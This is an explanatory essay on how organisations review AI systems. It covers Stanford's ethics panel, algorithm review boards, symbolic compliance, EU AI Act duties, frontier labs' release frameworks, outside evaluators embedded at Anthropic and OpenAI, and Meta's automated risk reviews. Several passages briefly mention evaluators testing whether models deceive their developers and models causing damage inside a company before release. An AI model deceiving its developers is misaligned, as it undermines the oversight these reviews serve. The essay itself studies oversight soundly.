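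One large project aimed to build AI tutors. The panel asked whether the tutors would replace teachers and whether a system that learned to keep students enrolled would neglect those most likely to drop out. The researchers committed to designing the tutors for classrooms with a teacher present and to consulting experts on educational equity throughout the project.

Another team wanted to sense people's stress at work. In its statement, the team mentioned oppressive employers but named no design feature that would protect workers from them. After talking with one of the chairs, the researchers promised to explain the importance of their privacy protections in every paper from the project. The panel accepted this promise, although it seems a fairly weak safeguard against an employer who buys the finished technology.

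### Did the requirement change the research?

Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the lead researchers of the 35 small projects, and 23 responded. Of those, 58% felt that the review had influenced their design, though this doesn't show how many designs changed. If the review had no influence on the other 12 projects, the share would fall to about 38%.

In interviews with 16 researchers, four could name something concrete they had changed because of the review. Two of these changes were significant, and one of them might lead a project to reorganise its main research question around privacy. Six other researchers expected the review to shape their work later. One said the panel's comments might have made a difference if they had come before the team collected its data.

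Everyone who answered the survey was willing to go through the review again, which suggests some buy-in. But 37% of the researchers whom the panel had not asked to respond would go through it again only if required, so the requirement reached people whom a voluntary review would probably have missed. All those who had been through the extra rounds said they would do it voluntarily.

Two details from the interviews help explain this goodwill. An engineering researcher said a team spent two hours thinking up bad uses of its technology because it didn't want to embarrass itself in front of the panel. In another case, the panel asked a team studying sea levels how it would share findings with nearby indigenous communities, but dropped the point when a researcher explained that being near an ice sheet doesn't make local sea levels change more. The researcher appreciated dealing with people who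 listened instead of a form that required an answer.

This evidence has clear weaknesses. Nobody measured the researchers' attitudes beforehand, and a few said they had applied partly because of the ethics review. Researchers who might want another grant had a reason to be polite, although the interviewers came from outside the panel and the funding programme. The panel had no members from affected communities, which Bernstein and colleagues call an obvious limitation.

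The review has lasted, which at least suggests that researchers will tolerate it. By November 2024 it had covered more than 160 proposals and $67 million of research funding, according to a letter to the US National Science Foundation from Stanford HAI (2024) and scholars who work with the panel. The letter describes a team that planned to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic, a tool that someone could also use to design poisons. The team found existing guidance on this risk inadequate and went back to the panel for more help, though it didn't have to. This is one case reported by the people who run the review, but it is a good sign of buy-in.

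Stanford's researchers meet the panel before they have built anything, and a company could copy that timing, because changes are expensive by the time a launch gate applies. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that companies could tie the review to how they allocate staff. At the bank, the product manager would get six engineers only after the team had talked to the debt adviser. The bank would still need a later check, because the assistant that launches in March may do things nobody planned in the autumn. Stanford deals with this by reviewing each project again in its annual grant report.

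The setting would be harder to copy, because a Stanford researcher controls the project's design and has no launch date. Even so, nearly all the researchers interviewed said time pressure would have kept them from taking part in a more burdensome process.

Requiring review isn't enough to get these results. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) points out that many research funders ask applicants about impact in terms such as "public benefit", which gives them little incentive to mention harms. Stanford's first applicants also played down risks, until the panel began to ask for a specific remedy for each one. Medical research has required ethics approval for much longer, and Dawson, Lignou and colleagues (2019), in *Why research ethics should add retrospective review*, argue that it has become a box-ticking exercise for some researchers. They recommend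 reviewing studies afterwards as well.

### Review boards and their powers

Some organisations have permanent boards that review algorithms before or during use. For *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance*, Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort (2024) interviewed 17 people who work with AI or data science. Eight reported such a board. Four of the boards were in health care, two in finance, one in technology and one in government.

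Five of the eight boards could decide whether a project went ahead: both finance boards and three of the four health boards. The technology board, the government board and the other health board could only advise. Most of the boards had authority, so it would be wrong to say that review boards generally lack it. They may well lack it more often in technology companies, but one technology board is too few to show that.

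Hadley and colleagues suggest that the difference reflects corporate culture. Banks already had risk officers who checked financial models, so a board for algorithms could take over an existing power. Ten of the 17 interviewees considered this kind of integration important for success, making it the most frequently mentioned factor. A technology company creating a new board has to take the power to stop a launch from whoever has it now. Six interviewees said enforcing responsibility was a challenge, especially where the board couldn't stop a project.

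Boards with power can be slow. One interviewee in finance said approval could be almost instant for a low-risk model but took two weeks to a month for a complex one. In health care, approval for a tool that works with electronic patient records could take more than a year, with several checkpoints of three to seven weeks each. An engineer would accept near-instant approval far more readily than a wait of more than a year. One organisation had required every developer to present to the board in person, but switched to written reviews because the meetings were too hard to schedule. Written reviews save time but remove the conversation that the sea-level researcher valued.

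Boards can also be slow because their members have other jobs. Five of the eight boards relied on volunteers, and one interviewee had trouble getting work from them on time. Some organisations give the decision to one senior person instead, which is faster, but interviewees worried about conflicts of interest and about what happens when that person leaves.

Hadley and colleagues conclude that boards are among the more effective ways to govern AI inside an organisation. Their evidence is thin, because they interviewed people who were likely to be active in responsible AI, and almost none of those with a board could define success. Several organisations counted reviews, approvals or registered tools. One finance interviewee treated a lack of public failures as success, but a company with an ineffective board could also avoid public failures by luck.

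### How compliance becomes symbolic

A board that only counts approvals could be engaging in symbolic compliance, or box-ticking by a whole organisation. The sociologist Lauren Edelman developed this idea by studying American employers after the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which banned discrimination at work but left unclear what employers had to do to comply. In a 1992 article, *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures*, Edelman argued that employers responded by creating equal-opportunity offices and written policies. These could help workers, but an employer could also have both and keep promoting the same kinds of people as before.

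Edelman's later book *Working Law* (2016) adds that judges came to accept such offices and policies as evidence that an employer treated people fairly, often without asking whether these measures worked, so employers in effect helped to define what the law required of them.

The legal scholar Ari Ezra Waldman found a similar pattern in privacy. *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020) describes companies responding to privacy laws with impact assessments, training courses, audits and privacy officers. Compliance staff often treated the law as a source of risk to the company, so the work shifted from protecting users to producing records to protect the company. Waldman drew partly on interviews, so his work is better evidence of how this happens than of how often.

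This can happen without anyone acting in bad faith. Suppose the bank's compliance department has to prove that the debt adviser reviewed the assistant. It asks for a signed form because a signature is easy to store and show to a regulator. The engineers learn that the bank needs a signature and stop telling the adviser about problems that might delay it, so the adviser knows less than before even though everyone has followed the rule.

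For *Do Responsible AI Artifacts Advance Stakeholder Goals?*, Kawakami, Wilkinson and Chouldechova interviewed 19 people from law and civil society in 2023 and showed them documents that companies publish about their models. The participants valued such documents but worried that companies would write them about their most admirable systems and leave out the riskiest. They also feared that companies would use disclosure to shift the duty of responsible use onto users. The study didn't check these fears against companies' behaviour.

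Deng and colleagues recommend that regulators prioritize substantive accountability over procedural compliance. At the bank, a regulator could ask for one concern the adviser raised, the engineers' reply, and the test that resolved it. A team could invent this record, but that would take more effort than collecting a signature, and the adviser could contradict it.

### What the EU AI Act requires

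The European Union's AI Act makes some internal review compulsory. Companies that develop a high-risk system must run a risk management process throughout its life, keep technical documentation and design it so that people can oversee it. The high-risk category includes software that assesses whether a person is creditworthy. The bank's assistant, which answers questions about existing loans, is probably not high-risk, but it probably would be if the bank later let it judge who could afford a new loan.

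Some organisations that use high-risk systems, including public bodies and companies that score people's credit, must also assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before the first use. They have to describe the groups the system is likely to affect, the harms those groups might suffer, and the plan for human oversight. The Act's preamble suggests consulting representatives of affected groups and independent experts, but the binding articles don't require it, so a bank could meet this duty without talking to a debt adviser.

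For most of the high-risk uses on the Act's list, including credit scoring, the developer checks its own compliance without needing outside approval. This keeps costs down, but it resembles the conditions Edelman described, in which companies work out for themselves what a broad legal duty means.

As adopted in 2024, the Act applied most duties for high-risk AI from 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to move the date to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have to meet safety rules.

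Since 2 August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had separate duties to evaluate their models, assess and reduce large-scale risks, and report serious incidents. The Commission gained the power to fine them a year later.

### Who signs off on a frontier model

The companies that build these models have also written their own release rules. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on severe risks and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or an appointee then decides whether to release the model, and the board of directors can reverse that decision.

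The 2025 versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* gave the chief executive and an officer responsible for the policy the final decision on whether safeguards were adequate, and required them to inform the board and the company's trustees. Google DeepMind's 2025 *Frontier Safety Framework* left the decision to an "appropriate corporate governance body", a term that gives outsiders little idea of who decides.

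In these documents, the safety reviewers advise and the top executives decide, as with the bank's debt adviser. There is a good reason for this, since a release has benefits and drawbacks that safety staff don't have to weigh. But the person who can overrule the reviewers is also responsible for the company's revenue. The frameworks deal mainly with catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons, so they give little guidance on who would stop a model that gives bad advice to people in debt.

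Published rules also can't show how engineers treat reviewers day to day, and independent field studies inside frontier labs are scarce. One well-known account comes from Jan Leike, who co-led an OpenAI team working on the control of future, much more capable AI. He resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power for its research.

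His complaint about computing power was specific, and he made it after OpenAI had published an earlier version of its framework. Written rules for assessing a dangerous model do not guarantee that the people studying the danger get the resources they need. However, he left after losing arguments over priorities and may have described them unfairly, and OpenAI has reorganised its safety work several times since.

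### Outside inspectors at Anthropic and OpenAI

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave the non-profit evaluator access to their most capable internal models. Previously, outside evaluators usually tested a finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a model can cause damage inside the company long before the public can use it. Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers, would benefit from more such work, but the argument is sound. Late reviews cause similar problems for ethics staff.

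Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, a Ukrainian news report, puts the team at six people and quotes the terms of their access. The team has company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require redactions in narrow categories such as customer data, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified.

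An inspection three weeks later shows the value and limits of such access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Here Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a broader scope than the categories it had described in October. METR shared its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

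METR also publicly disagreed with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models as of July 2026 was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed one of Anthropic's early-warning thresholds. A reviewer who needed the company's approval to publish might have had to leave out the disagreement.

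The redactions led to a dispute between Anthropic and a committee of the British Parliament, which had asked for the full report on research acceleration. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, Pip White (2026), refused because the missing material could help other AI developers. She accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne (2026), replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. Anthropic has a reasonable case against publishing its research methods, but a much weaker one against showing them privately to a few legislators, provided they can keep them secret.

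OpenAI's programme is more restricted. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which the company published in November 2026, names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the assessors. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its own access is not comparable to that.

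Transluce, a non-profit research lab, has six weeks from early December to study how well OpenAI tests its models for deception and similar behaviour. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides on any request for more access. It can ask for redactions, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. In return, Transluce may report which requests OpenAI refused and whether the restrictions affected its conclusions. Transluce takes no payment, and the OpenAI board's safety committee gets an unredacted copy of the report. Apollo Research has six people working inside OpenAI for four months. Its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says the right to explain the limits of its work publicly is an essential part of the agreement.

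The rules on talking to employees matter most for engineers' acceptance. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee OpenAI hasn't pre-approved contacts Apollo's team, the assessors must involve the company before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded a safety research group, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

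An engineer with a vague worry might not raise it with an outside reviewer if the conversation has to go through the company first. In October, OpenAI dismissed a researcher who says the company objected to how he communicated with METR. The dismissal could make engineers there more reluctant, though nobody has studied whether it does.

Critics disagree about how much such programmes are worth. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued before the October announcement that METR has too few staff, is too close socially to people at the labs, and has only authority that Anthropic can withdraw. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed OpenAI's pilot because nobody forced the company to run it, but said it doesn't fulfil Altman's promise. Gyges is right about authority, since none of the published terms lets an assessor stop a release.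 The assessors' main power is to tell the public what they think, within the limits on publication. That can still embarrass a company into acting, especially if its own employees read the report.

Most of these assessors are AI researchers, so engineers have less reason to doubt that they understand a model. They are independent, but they lack a debt adviser's knowledge of what happens to borrowers. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, which is closer to a domain expert. A lab would still have to ask someone who works with people in debt to learn how its model affects them.

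### When software does the reviewing

Other companies are trying to make review cheaper by using fewer people. The best-known case is Meta's plan to automate most of its product risk reviews. According to a May 2025 NPR report, a product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually receive an instant decision, with a list of risks and requirements. The team would then confirm for itself that it had met the requirements. Reviewers previously had to approve a product before launch, but under the plan engineers would mostly operate that gate themselves.

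Part of Meta's review was compulsory. A 2019 settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission requires the company to assess privacy risks before it releases a new or changed product. A review required in this way can continue with fewer human reviewers, as happened when Meta cut its risk staff that October.

Zvika Krieger, a former director of responsible innovation at Meta, told NPR that earlier self-reviews had sometimes become box-ticking exercises that missed significant risks. He isn't neutral, because he had led the kind of work that Meta was cutting. Meta is no more neutral in claiming that its software had proved more accurate than people, and there seems to be no public comparison of what each missed.

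Such a comparison would need to measure both the time saved and the dangerous changes missed. In an invented example, a bank makes 1,000 changes to its software a year, 20 of which could seriously harm customers. If people spend an hour reviewing each change, the reviews take 1,000 hours. If software instead approves 900 changes immediately and people spend three hours on each of the other 100, the bank saves 700 hours, and the engineers behind the 900 changes have no review to resent. But if only 16 of the 20 dangerous changes are among the 100, the other four are released without review by anyone outside the team.

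This could still be the better arrangement. People who rush through 1,000 reviews will miss things too, perhaps more than four, and three hours on a risky change may reveal problems that one hour wouldn't. The bank can't tell which arrangement is better without knowing the error rates of both.

It also can't learn much from a small audit. If reviewers reread 100 of the 900 approved changes at random, the chance that they find at least one of the four dangerous ones is about 38%:

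1 − (800/900 × 799/899 × 798/898 × 797/897) ≈ 0.38

A clean audit would therefore be weak evidence that the software works. The reviewers would do better to focus on changes that affect a new group of customers or involve arrears.

The larger problem is that the software has only the information engineers enter. When asked on the form whether a change affects vulnerable customers, an engineer who doesn't know that moving a payment date can be a sign of money trouble will honestly answer no. A debt adviser might have asked what customers use the feature for. An automated review depends more on engineers' knowledge and goodwill than a meeting does, because nobody asks follow-up questions.

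Software is well suited to sorting cases and checking routine requirements, such as whether a team has removed account numbers from its test data. For other checks, the bank could have the adviser write some of the questions and read the engineers' answers on every change that concerns missed payments. It could also let her send any of those changes to a human reviewer, even if the software has approved it. The engineers would lose some of the time they had saved, but only on the changes where she is most likely to know something they don't.
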